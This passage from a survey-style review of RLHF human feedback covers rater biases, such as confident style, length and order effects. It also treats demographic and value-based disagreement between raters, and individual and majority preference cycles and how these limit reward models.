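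These were games with sequences of moves, whereas most RLHF for language models compares single responses, for which partial return and regret are largely equivalent. The distinction could matter more for training AI agents on long tasks. The closest evidence for chat data comes from the reworded PluriHarms prompts, but the rewording changed the text people judged, not the question they answered about it.

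### Confident style, length and order

The way a response is written can affect judgments of its content, even when the question stays the same. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had one group of crowdworkers score responses from 1 to 5 and another mark specific errors. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less, perhaps because they take effort to find.

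The researchers then secretly instructed the models to write either cautiously or authoritatively, and checked a sample of 300 responses for each error type themselves. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the writing was assertive. They also thought the cautious responses contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers' checks found fewer. Cautious responses tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers acknowledge that their checks were not strictly unbiased, but the checks provide a standard other than the crowdworkers' impressions.

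Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores. Better responses may also sound more confident, so the correlation alone does not show that confidence raised the scores. Hosking and colleagues also found that responses from Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than responses of the same quality from Cohere's Command model. This is consistent with the worry that RLHF rewards confidence, but the two models differed in other ways.

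Later work also supports separating overall preference from judgments of content. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants judging sentence by sentence agreed with a human's and an AI's annotations about equally often. But when asked for an overall preference, 43.9% chose the AI and 23.4% chose the human. The paper attributes the gap to style and structure, though participants also tended to favor the AI's corrections slightly, so content may explain part of it. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that arguments written by language models changed people's ratings of how plausible an answer was.

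The evidence on length is weaker. *Arguments that Alter Minds* found almost no relationship between an argument's length and the change in people's ratings. In Bansal and colleagues' human comparisons, preferred and rejected responses both averaged 49.5 words. Those responses had a limit of 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, so their lengths could not differ as much as those of the 356-word and 53-word answers about necklaces. Bansal and colleagues caution that people may still prefer longer responses in other settings.

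Order seems to matter little to human raters. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual evaluation, repeated 10% of its comparisons with the two responses swapped. On average, the human verdict stayed the same more than 90% of the time, and the changes include ordinary inconsistency as well as order effects. HelpSteer2-Preference found that raters favored the second response by 5.1 percentage points. Raters may have remembered the last response better, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses.

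### Beliefs about the AI and its training

People's choices may also depend on what they think the AI can do. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, asked people to compare videos of a simulated self-driving car. One video in each pair showed faster driving that would be dangerous if the car made a mistake, and the other showed slower, safer driving. Beforehand, some participants watched the car drive well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and some watched neither.

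People who had seen the crash chose the safer driving more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who saw no introductory video. The analysis covered 46 people per group and only the answers they gave with extremely high confidence.

Responding to the crash video may be reasonable, since driving close to a cliff may be best for a perfect driver but terrible for a clumsy one. Dandekar and colleagues prove that, under simplified conditions, misjudging the value of one action by δ can lower the trained policy's expected total reward by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight given to each later step relative to the one before. At γ = 0.9, the loss is at most ten times δ.

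In their simulations, accurate beliefs about the agent's error rate usually, but not always, produced the best policy. When the agent made a random move 10% of the time, labels based on perfect play led to an average reward of 3.11, compared with 1.47 for labels based on the correct error rate. When the agent made a random move half the time, labels based on the correct error rate led to the higher average reward, −7.36 compared with −8.45.

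People sometimes answer differently when they know their answers will train an AI. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) describes experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. The five experiments each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's report on the research, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Participants who knew they were training an AI changed their choices to teach it to make fair offers, even when they would not benefit. They kept doing so in a later session, after the researchers told them their choices would no longer train it.

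In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), Treiman, Ho and Kool designed a task in which accepting unfair offers would increase people's current and future financial rewards. Participants training an AI still rejected such offers, which suggests that they relied more on intuition about fairness than on calculation.

Treiman and colleagues treat this behavior as bias in the training data, which it is for a developer who wants to predict how people behave when they aren't training an AI. But developers usually use RLHF to teach a model how it should respond, and a rater's view of how AI ought to behave may be closer to what they need. However, a developer cannot tell from the label whether the rater chose the response they would want to receive or the one they thought would set a good example.

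### Why more labels do not help

A confident style pushes many raters in the same direction, so its effect does not average out as random wavering does. One can represent this by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B) + b[s(A) − s(B)])

A reward model fitted to raters' labels learns r + b·s, where r is the quality the developer wants to measure, s is how assertive a response sounds, and b is how strongly assertiveness sways raters. It learns the sum because the labels don't separate r from b·s.

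Suppose two responses are equally good, but one sounds more confident and gains 0.4 points of reward as a result. Raters will choose it about 60% of the time instead of 50%. The measured share will usually fall within ten percentage points of 60% with 100 labels, and within one percentage point with 10,000, so collecting more labels reduces the random error but not the bias. Training the policy can then magnify the bias. At β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.4 multiplies the odds of the confident response by e^4, or about 55.

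Order effects are easier to remove than the effects of assertive wording. If the developer randomizes which response comes first, position no longer favors a particular kind of response. Randomizing the order doesn't remove the effect of assertiveness, because assertiveness is part of the text. Detecting that effect takes an outside check, such as verifying the facts or randomly varying the style. If people simply enjoy confident writing, their preference is an error only when the developer treats the label as evidence that the response is accurate.

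### Tested remedies

Combining scores and choices can draw on the strengths of both. Zhao and colleagues used choices to rank the paintings, then placed the ranking on a five-point scale using reference paintings whose scores the experts agreed on. Two statistical methods gave the same order for 98.5% of pairs, and their scores differed by an average of 0.157 points, or 0.282 without the reference paintings. The result therefore depends little on which method is used, but both methods would inherit any bias that the experts shared.

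*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) proposes collecting quick thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings first, then using direct choices to separate the strongest candidates. The method beat the few existing alternatives, though only in simulations.

Training raters and showing them how the AI performs can both change their answers, as the driving and grid experiments showed, but there is no comparable evidence that either improves chatbot labels. If raters are trained to follow a formula that leaves out something they care about, their answers will become more consistent but reflect less of what they value. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters a representative sample of the current model's behavior, because showing only its best moments would manipulate them.

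Asking separately about factual accuracy is only a partial remedy, because Hosking and colleagues found that confident writing biased those judgments too. They suggested using trained raters with suitable incentives, but did not test this. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) tested incentives for people checking AI-suggested labels, and found that bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference. However, people let more errors through when reporting an error meant the extra work of correcting it.

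## Why different raters prefer different responses

Raters disagree about features of a response such as its length or a refusal to answer, while a confident tone sways many of them the same way. *Diverging Preferences*, by Zhang and colleagues, studies these disagreements using the individual labels that had been combined in the public versions of MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

The researchers called a pair diverging if raters preferred opposite responses and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, four raters per pair reported the strength of their preferences directly. HelpSteer2's raters scored each response from 1 to 5, so the researchers counted a one-point gap as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging.

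Individual raters' inconsistency could produce many of these splits. Suppose four raters all prefer the same response in each pair, but each independently picks the other one 10% of the time. At least one of them will then pick the other response on 34% of pairs. Strong preferences in both directions are harder to explain this way, and they were less common. Different raters significantly preferred opposite responses in 74 of 500 MultiPref test pairs (15%) and 69 of 576 HelpSteer2 test pairs (12%).

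### What the responses differed on

The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories in four classes:

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% | Pretending to be a database server |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% | 356 or 53 words about necklaces |
| Style | Formatting | 20% | 32% | A list or headings to compare two kinds of hot pot |
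| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% | Whether to list ways to physically discipline a pet |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% | Whether to attempt a garbled arithmetic problem |
| Refusals | Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% | Ideas for a game about overthrowing the US government |
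| Refusals | Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% | Two ways to reject a claim that Latinos are privileged |
| Errors | Mistakes and broken output | 14% | 24% | Two wrong algorithms for a number theory problem |

The percentages in each column add up to about 160% because a pair can have several causes. Length was the most common cause in both datasets. Earlier research found that raters favor longer responses on average, but individuals often disagree about how much detail they want.

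The examples involve different kinds of disagreement. In one, a person had overheard the term "Schrödinger's cat" and wanted an explanation. One response brought up the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, and the other kept to the apparent absurdity of applying quantum mechanics to a cat. Which is better depends on how much physics the reader knows. In the pet example, one response said that physical discipline is never acceptable, and the other listed supposedly acceptable methods. Raters who prefer different responses there may disagree about what is moral.

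The low share of errors supports Zhang and colleagues' view that most disagreements come from taste or ambiguity, but the exact percentages are uncertain. The raters did not explain their choices, so the researchers inferred the causes from the texts. Three of the researchers independently coded 50 new pairs from each dataset and reached only moderate agreement (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58). With samples this small, a figure such as 38% could easily be off by ten percentage points.

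The list also has no category for raters who had no real preference. If one of them guesses between a long response and a short one, the pair will look like a disagreement about length.

### Country, background and personal values

Some of these differences might follow nationality, age or politics. Before collecting the Community Alignment dataset, Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips, and chose among four short responses to each.

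For most prompts, the responses differed along one of two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to individual self-expression. Two responses leaned toward opposite ends of the scale, a third was balanced, and a fourth was a language model's default answer. The researchers excluded the default answers and averaged each person's remaining choices into a score from 0 to 1 on each scale.

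In all five countries, scores clustered around the middle, with many people on either side. The two scales accounted for little of the variation between countries. Averages over 3,000 people contain little random error, so this is good evidence that nationality matters little for everyday prompts like these. Nationality may matter more for questions about religion or politics.

The evidence for lasting differences between individuals is weaker. Each person saw only about seven prompts per scale. People choosing at random would also get scores that cluster around the middle, with a standard deviation of at least 0.15. A better test would check whether a person's choices on half the prompts predict their choices on the other half.

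PRISM's conversations were more often about values and controversies, and its results varied more by region. Kirk and colleagues ranked 21 models using ratings from 1,246 participants. Compared with the overall ranking, one small model ranked seven places lower among participants born in Asia, and another ranked seven places higher among those born in Africa. But random groups of 100 participants also produced very different rankings, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

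Differences in what people ask about could also affect the rankings. Kirk and colleagues tested whether gender, age, birth region, ethnicity and religion predicted the topics that participants raised. Of the associations they tested, 11% were significant at the 1% level, about ten times as many as chance would produce. For example, older people asked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked more about abortion than people from any other region did. Preferences still differed when seven religious and seven irreligious participants all asked some version of "Does God exist?"

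Before they talked to the models, PRISM's participants also rated the importance of various qualities. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged 86 to 89 out of 100, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. Alignment with people's values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26. People largely agreed that a model should be accurate and write well, but not on whether it should reflect their values. Even the most popular model among Americans would be the favorite of at most 45% of participants when shown beside three random alternatives.

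### Group differences in judgments of safety

Group differences are easier to measure when everyone judges the same material. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans rate the same 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label. Each rater answered 16 questions about harm, bias and other problems, and answering yes to any of them counted as rating the conversation unsafe.

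*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a person wrote "let's look for the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when they returned. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. The gaps by gender (61% of women and 55% of men) and age (67% of the oldest group and 55% of Generation Z) were smaller. The researchers chose this conversation as an illustration, so the racial gap is probably larger than usual.

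For the broader analysis, Homan and colleagues combined these ratings with others from the United States and India, for a total of 252 raters and 1,340 conversations. They used multilevel models, which give each rater and each conversation its own adjustment. Without those adjustments, a few unusually strict raters could make their whole demographic group look strict.

In the analysis, race and gender together had a strong effect on ratings that neither trait explained alone, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women. Indigenous and South Asian raters were especially sensitive to how harmful a conversation was. But only ten raters identified as Indigenous, so the results for them are tentative.

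PluriHarms gives the clearest estimate of how much background explains. Li and colleagues recorded the demographics, moral views and personal values of the 100 people who rated its 150 prompts. They then calculated how much of the variation in harm ratings each set of predictors explained:

| Predictors | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Rater traits | 2.3% |
| Rater traits and combinations of them | 6.9% |
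| Features of the prompt | 27.3% |

Raters gave higher harm scores if they used social media more or had more experience of toxicity online. Men, liberals and more educated people gave lower scores. Race, religion, income and sexual orientation did not predict scores on their own. Political differences were larger when combined with experience of online toxicity.

Traits are weak predictors, even after accounting for prompt features. Li and colleagues rightly point out that traits could not have explained most of the variation, because much of it comes from differences between prompts. But after subtracting the 27.3% that prompt features explain, traits account for only about 3% of the remaining variation, or 9% with combinations of traits. These shares would be somewhat higher if one could subtract all the differences between prompts.

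The trait results also look more certain than they are. The model adjusted for differences between prompts but not between raters, so it treated 150 ratings from one person much like ratings from 150 people. The analysis of combinations used 24 predictors for 100 people. In an ordinary regression, 24 traits unrelated to the scores would explain about a quarter of the variation in people's average scores by chance.

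Most of the variation among raters remains after accounting for their demographics and measured values. Some of it must reflect personal tastes and experiences that the surveys did not capture, and some is noise, such as when a person rates similar prompts inconsistently. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in how inconsistent raters were.

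The way researchers recruit people can also create an apparent difference between groups. Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models trained on Community Alignment were much worse at predicting the choices of people with at most a secondary education when those people's labels were not in the training data. These people did not differ from others in English proficiency or choice of topics. But nearly all of them had joined in a second recruitment wave, which aimed to include more people with less education, so it is unclear whether education or something about the second wave caused the gap.

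### Different values or different readings

Two raters may also disagree because they understand the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another emotionally supportive. Ghafouri and colleagues call this measurement non-invariance, a term from psychology for a question that measures different things in different groups. They argue that developers should respond by improving the instructions, whereas personalization may be appropriate when people have different values.

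Asking raters the same question again will not reveal that they interpret it differently, because each rater can be consistent in their own interpretation. For example, if a user writes that their father has died, one rater may always choose a list of practical steps, while another may always choose a message of sympathy.

Differential item functioning analysis can detect such differences. It checks whether groups that give similar answers overall still respond differently to particular items. For example, suppose two groups say whether each of 200 responses is helpful, with half the responses informative but cold and half warm but vague:

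| | Informative responses called helpful | Warm responses called helpful | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Group 2 | 40% | 80% | 60% |

Neither group is stricter overall, but they clearly apply "helpful" to different things. Rasch models, which psychologists developed for scoring tests, can separate general strictness from this kind of difference. In a simplified version, the log-odds that rater j says that text n has property i are

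θ(n) − δ(i) − α(j) − μ(i, j)

θ is how strongly the text shows the underlying quality, δ is how difficult the property is to satisfy, and α is how strict the rater is in general. μ is any extra strictness the rater applies to that property. A rater who is harsh about everything has a high α and a μ of zero, while a rater with an unusual idea of "helpful" has a large μ for that property.

*Rating the Raters* (2026) used terms like these to compare language models with human raters on questions about hate speech. The models appeared to read the questions about severe content more literally than people did, but applied the overall label "hate speech" more broadly. Researchers can use the same method to compare groups of human raters.

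Researchers can also use factor analysis, which finds sets of ratings that rise and fall together. If ratings for "helpful" rise with those for "accurate" in one group of raters and with those for "kind" in another, the two groups probably use "helpful" differently. Interviews can then establish what raters meant by the word.

Groups of raters may differ because they interpret "helpful" differently or because they value different things, and a statistical difference alone doesn't show which. Group 2 might understand "helpful" as the developer does but care more about warmth. Researchers could ask raters which response is more informative, which is more supportive and which they would rather receive. If two raters would rather receive the same response but disagree about which is more helpful, they are probably interpreting the word differently. If they agree about what each response offers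 but want different ones, they have different priorities. Researchers could also define "helpful" and ask again, which should reduce any disagreement about the word's meaning.

Aroyo and colleagues compared the majority verdict on each of the 350 conversations in the DICES data with a label from the company's safety experts. The two differed on 34% of conversations, and in most of these the experts said unsafe and the majority said safe. The experts also wrote the raters' guidelines, so they may have applied rules that the raters read differently. Or the two groups may have had different standards of safety. The researchers acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere beliefs from rater error and poor task design.

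Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) tried to rule out one kind of error in hate speech labels by checking what raters had noticed. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, they analyzed HateXplain, a dataset in which three people labeled each social media post as hate speech, offensive or normal and highlighted the words that justified their label. Of 950 test posts on which raters disagreed, 405 (42.6%) were split only between "hate speech" and "offensive".

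On those posts, raters who chose different labels highlighted much the same words. Their average overlap was 0.586 (1 means identical selections), compared with 0.568 for raters who chose the same label. Some pairs of raters highlighted exactly the same words and still disagreed about the label. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that raters usually saw the same evidence but drew the line between offensive and hateful speech in different places.

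This makes careless reading a less likely explanation, though even a careless reader might highlight something as conspicuous as a slur. It does not show why raters drew the line where they did. They may have defined hate speech differently, or shared a definition but disagreed about how much harm a post does. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate cultural differences from personal interpretations, or rule out noise entirely.

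A rater's values can also affect how they interpret the instructions. A rater may read "helpful" as "supportive" because they value support in a conversation. A developer who then defines "helpful" as "informative" will get more consistent labels, but only by favoring the raters who prefer informative responses.

### Accepting more than one response

Raters who must choose one response can look more divided than they are. Two people may both find a long answer and a short one acceptable, yet choose differently. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, avoided this problem by asking 20 Malaysians to judge whether each of three responses was acceptable, and letting them accept any number. The prompts concerned subjects such as language, religion and work, and three people judged the responses to each prompt.

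On 85 of 107 prompts (79%), two or more of the responses were each accepted by at least two of the three raters. Individual raters accepted two or three responses 70% of the time. On a prompt about the use of Malay in private companies, all three raters accepted a response with pragmatic workplace advice, and two also accepted one that discussed the tension between national identity and business communication. A system that keeps only the most accepted response would discard the second one.

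Chua and colleagues call these discarded responses a hidden consensus, but the 79% figure mostly reflects how readily participants accepted responses, which they did in 625 of 963 cases (65%). If each person had accepted each response independently with that probability, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that they had considered the alternatives. The sample is small, and the researchers do not present it as representative of Malaysia.

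The study shows that raters who choose one response may still accept the other. It does not show how often people choose different responses while accepting both, because participants were not asked for their favorite. When a forced choice splits raters evenly, each side may find the other's choice acceptable, in which case a developer could satisfy everyone with either response. But if each side finds the other's choice unacceptable, either response would disappoint half the raters. Asking raters about acceptability as well as preference would distinguish the two cases.

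## Preference cycles in individuals and in groups

Someone who prefers response A to response B, and B to C, would normally be expected to prefer A to C. Preferences that follow this rule are called transitive. If the person prefers C to A instead, their preferences form a cycle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) explains that ordinary reward models cannot represent a cycle, because a model that scores A above B and B above C must also score A above C.

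Discussions of RLHF often don't distinguish cycles in one person's preferences from cycles in a group's. A group's majority votes can form a cycle even when every member has a consistent ranking. Whether individuals have cyclic preferences is a separate question, which psychologists have debated for more than fifty years.

The argument has lasted because random variation in a person's choices can produce cycles even when their underlying preferences are not cyclic. Suppose a rater ranks three responses A, B, C and picks the one they prefer with probability 0.8 on each pair, which would explain the 68% repeat rate in the small retest of chatbot comparisons. Their three choices will form a cycle 16% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8). Guessing on every pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time. To find out whether the preferences themselves are cyclic, researchers have to ask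 each rater to repeat each choice many times.

### Comparing one attribute at a time

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, described a sensible-looking rule that leads to cycles. An employer cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable. If two applicants' IQ scores differ by more than 3 points, the employer picks the one with the higher score. Otherwise, the employer picks the one with more experience. Suppose there are three applicants:

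| Applicant | IQ | Years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| X | 120 | 6 |
| Y | 123 | 4 |
| Z | 126 | 2 |

The employer prefers X to Y and Y to Z because of their experience, but Z to X because of intelligence. A rater who chooses by accuracy when one response is clearly more accurate, and by style otherwise, could also have cyclic preferences.

Tversky designed five gambles to produce this pattern:

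| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as a black sector on a disc, so small differences in the chance were easy to ignore. Tversky tested 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who usually chose the bigger prize between neighboring gambles in the table but preferred gamble e to gamble a. Over five weekly sessions, these eight chose between the gambles in every pair 20 times, with unrelated gambles mixed in.

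One student in Tversky's experiment chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time. Six of the eight students had a cycle in their majority choices. Tversky judged five of the cycles statistically significant, but later researchers found an error in his test. Using a more accurate method, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) found that three were significant in *Violations of transitive preference*.

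Another student said that he chose the gamble with the higher prize when the two gambles were similar, and the one with the better odds when the gambles were far apart. When asked whether this could make his preferences intransitive, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

Tversky wanted to know whether he could produce preference cycles reliably, not how common they are. The cycles depended heavily on the gambles he used. In a separate group of 36 students, 13 showed the predicted pattern with the original gambles, but only 6 did when the odds were further apart.

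### When changing preferences look cyclic

Because people's answers vary, Tversky counted someone as preferring an option if they chose it more than half the time. He then tested weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that

if P(A over B) ≥ 1/2 and P(B over C) ≥ 1/2, then P(A over C) ≥ 1/2.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that people can break this rule without ever having cyclic preferences. They imagine a professor who teaches in a different building on each of three days and always prefers to meet a student at the nearest available place:

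| Day | Nearest | Second | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Alumni center | Library | Coffee shop |
| Wednesday | Library | Coffee shop | Alumni center |
| Friday | Coffee shop | Alumni center | Library |

Suppose a woman's ranking of three places changes from day to day. On two days out of three she prefers the alumni center to the library, on two she prefers the library to the coffee shop, and on two she prefers the coffee shop to the alumni center. A student who records only her overall choices will see a cycle with 67% support at every step, although her ranking within each day is consistent. A rater whose priorities shift over a working week could leave the same record.

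Regenwetter and colleagues therefore prefer a mixture model, which assumes that a person has some consistent ranking at every moment but may switch between rankings. P(A over B) is then the total probability of the rankings that put A above B. This model still rules out some patterns of choice. Any ranking with A above B and B above C also has A above C, so

P(A over C) ≥ P(A over B) + P(B over C) − 1

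This condition is called the triangle inequality. The professor's choice rates are exactly at its limit, since 1/3 = 2/3 + 2/3 − 1. Someone who chooses A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time must choose A over C at least 80% of the time. A rate of 70% would satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but is impossible for a person who only switches between consistent rankings. With five options or fewer, the mixture model can reproduce any set of choice rates that satisfies the inequality for every three options.

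The student who chose e over a 85% of the time violates the inequality. He chose a over d 45% of the time and d over e 85% of the time, so he should have chosen a over e at least 30% of the time, but he did so only 15% of the time. With 20 choices per pair, however, all of his violations together could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). Six of Tversky's eight students violated the inequality somewhere. Only one student's violations clearly exceeded what chance would explain (p = 0.01), and another's were borderline (p = 0.05).

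Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 18 students they had not selected for inconsistency. They used three sets of gambles: an updated version of Tversky's, one with equal average payoffs, and one with gift certificates as prizes. Only one student significantly violated the mixture model, and did so in both cash sets. The researchers concluded there was little evidence of cyclic preferences.

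### The dispute since 2011

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agreed that the evidence for cycles was "underwhelming" but argued that the triangle inequality can miss them. He compared two hypothetical people who each make the same three choices in 100 separate rounds:

| Choices in a round | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking A, B, C | 33 | 0 |
| Ranking C, A, B | 33 | 0 |
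| Ranking B, C, A | 34 | 0 |
| Cycle: A over B, B over C, C over A | 0 | 66 |
| Opposite cycle | 0 | 34 |
| Overall rate of A over B | 66% | 66% |
| Overall rate of B over C | 67% | 66% |
| Overall rate of A over C | 33% | 34% |

Person 1's preferences are never cyclic and Person 2's always are, yet their overall choice rates are almost identical and both satisfy the triangle inequality. Telling the two people apart requires a record of which choices each person made in the same round, and Tversky's data no longer exist in that form.

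Birnbaum's alternative assumes that people keep the same preferences throughout a round but make occasional errors. Asking the same question twice in a round reveals the error rate. By the same arithmetic as for repeat rates, a person whose two answers differ 18% of the time has an error rate of 10%. *Risky decision making* applied this method to gambles that researchers thought might produce cycles, and found that very few participants, if any, truly had cyclic preferences.

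A study of response times reached a different conclusion. People tend to choose more slowly, and make more errors, when they are nearly indifferent. If errors cause most cycles, then most cycles should include at least one slow choice. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, turned this idea into a formal test. They count someone as preferring A to B only if, for every time limit t,

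P(choosing A within t) ≥ P(choosing B within t)

They applied the test to two existing experiments on gambles, with 60 and 30 participants. They checked every loop of gambles that could form a cycle, such as a, b, c and back to a. The test could establish all the preferences in a loop 21% of the time in the larger experiment and 54% in the smaller one. Of those loops, an average of 19% per person were cyclic in the larger experiment and 14% in the smaller one. In the most common kind of cycle, people accepted a series of small tradeoffs but made the opposite choice when they faced the combined change. For example, they repeatedly gave up a little prize money for slightly better odds, then gave up much better odds for a much larger prize.

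Alós-Ferrer and colleagues consider this conclusive evidence, but it may not be. Their proof concerns a person's true choice rates and response times, which the smaller experiment estimated from only 20 choices per pair. In one of the cycles they present as genuine, a participant chose one gamble over another just 12 times out of 20. A person with no preference would choose a given gamble at least that often about a quarter of the time, though the response times would also have to fit. The test also assumes that stronger preferences lead to faster choices, which may not hold for someone who sometimes goes with a quick impression and sometimes calculates carefully, with different results.

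Other recent work also provides evidence of some cycles. Ranyard and colleagues fitted models of attribute-by-attribute comparison to data from Tversky's experiment and four later versions of it. A model that violates weak stochastic transitivity fit best for two-thirds of the participants about whom the models made predictions. They also report that earlier Bayesian analyses of the four later experiments found strong evidence against the triangle inequality for about a quarter of participants.

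How choices are displayed may explain part of the variation between studies. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) found violations of transitivity using the method that Regenwetter and colleagues recommend, but people were much more consistent when the display made it easier to judge each option as a whole.

Some people therefore probably do have cyclic preferences when they trade one simple attribute against another. It is less clear whether they have them when comparing chatbot responses. A rater who forms an overall impression of each response may be less prone to cycles than one who compares them criterion by criterion. Whether cycles appear may also depend on the topic. In *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, a study of moral preferences, the choices of all 28 participants were consistent with a single transitive ranking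 plus some errors.

### Majority cycles without inconsistent raters

Cycles in groups do not depend on how this dispute is resolved. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that majority votes can form a cycle when every voter is consistent. The smallest example needs three raters:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | A | B | C |
| Rater 2 | B | C | A |
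| Rater 3 | C | A | B |

Raters 1 and 3 prefer response A to B, raters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and raters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle. Whichever response a developer chooses, two of the three raters would prefer the same other response.

The Bradley–Terry model cannot fit these votes. It matches a 2-to-1 split when the winner scores ln 2, or about 0.69, more than the loser. A would have to score 0.69 more than B, B 0.69 more than C, and C 0.69 more than A. Together, these gaps would require A to score 2.08 more than itself.

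The model fits the data best when it gives all three responses the same score. When raters judge every pair equally often, the fitted scores depend only on how many comparisons each response wins, and here each wins three out of six. The model then predicts a 50% chance for each response in every pair, although the actual split is 67% to 33%. Its average loss is 0.693 per label, compared with 0.637 for a model that predicted the split correctly.

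The reward model therefore doesn't represent which response the majority prefers in each pair. Reinforcement learning on equal scores would leave the relative odds of A, B and C unchanged. Some newer preference models score pairs of responses instead of single responses, so they can represent cycles. A mixture of consistent rankings may also explain cycles in language models' own choices, according to *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026).

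Raters can disagree without their majority votes forming a cycle. Suppose they disagree only about length, and each prefers the response closest to their own ideal length. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority votes cannot form a cycle among an odd number of people with preferences like these. The response preferred by the rater with the median ideal length wins every vote. A cycle requires a more complicated disagreement, such as one that also involves tone or caution.

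### How likely majority cycles are

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that, when no vote is tied, a reward model can rank every pair the way the majority does if and only if there is no majority cycle. They also prove that in any longer cycle, three of its responses also form a cycle.

With only three responses, majority cycles are fairly rare even if raters' preferences are unrelated. If three raters each pick one of the six possible rankings at random, the chance of a cycle is 1 in 18 (5.6%). Liu and colleagues got a similar figure, about 6%, when they randomly varied the share of a population holding each ranking.

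The chance grows with the number of responses because there are more sets of three that could form a cycle. Thirty responses can be divided into ten separate sets of three. If rankings are random, the chance that none of the ten forms a cycle is (17/18)^10, or 56%, so the chance of at least one cycle is 44% or more. With 300 responses, it is at least 99.7%. Liu and colleagues prove a general version for n responses and three or more raters:

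P(at least one cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The proof assumes that every rater has a strict ranking of all the responses and that raters form their rankings independently. In the simplest version, every ranking is equally likely, which means that no response is better than any other in the raters' shared opinion. Real responses often differ in ways that almost everyone recognizes, such as whether they answer the question.

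Liu and colleagues acknowledge that assuming equally likely rankings can be unrealistic, and extend the result to responses of unequal quality. Each response i has a weight λ(i). A rater picks a first choice with probability proportional to these weights, then picks each later choice from the remaining responses in the same way. The weights must stay within fixed limits as the number of responses grows, and the constants in the result depend on those limits and on the number of raters.

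Clear differences in quality make a cycle much less likely in a small set of responses. If three responses have weights of 100, 10 and 1, a rater will prefer each response to the next best 91% of the time, and the best to the worst 99% of the time. The chance of a majority cycle among three raters is then about 1 in 14,000, compared with 1 in 18 when the weights are equal. Cycles still become likely if the number of responses grows without limit, because many responses must then be close in quality.

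The version with unequal weights is also weaker evidence against reward models than it may seem. Under its assumptions, the probability that a random rater prefers response i to response j is

λ(i) / (λ(i) + λ(j))

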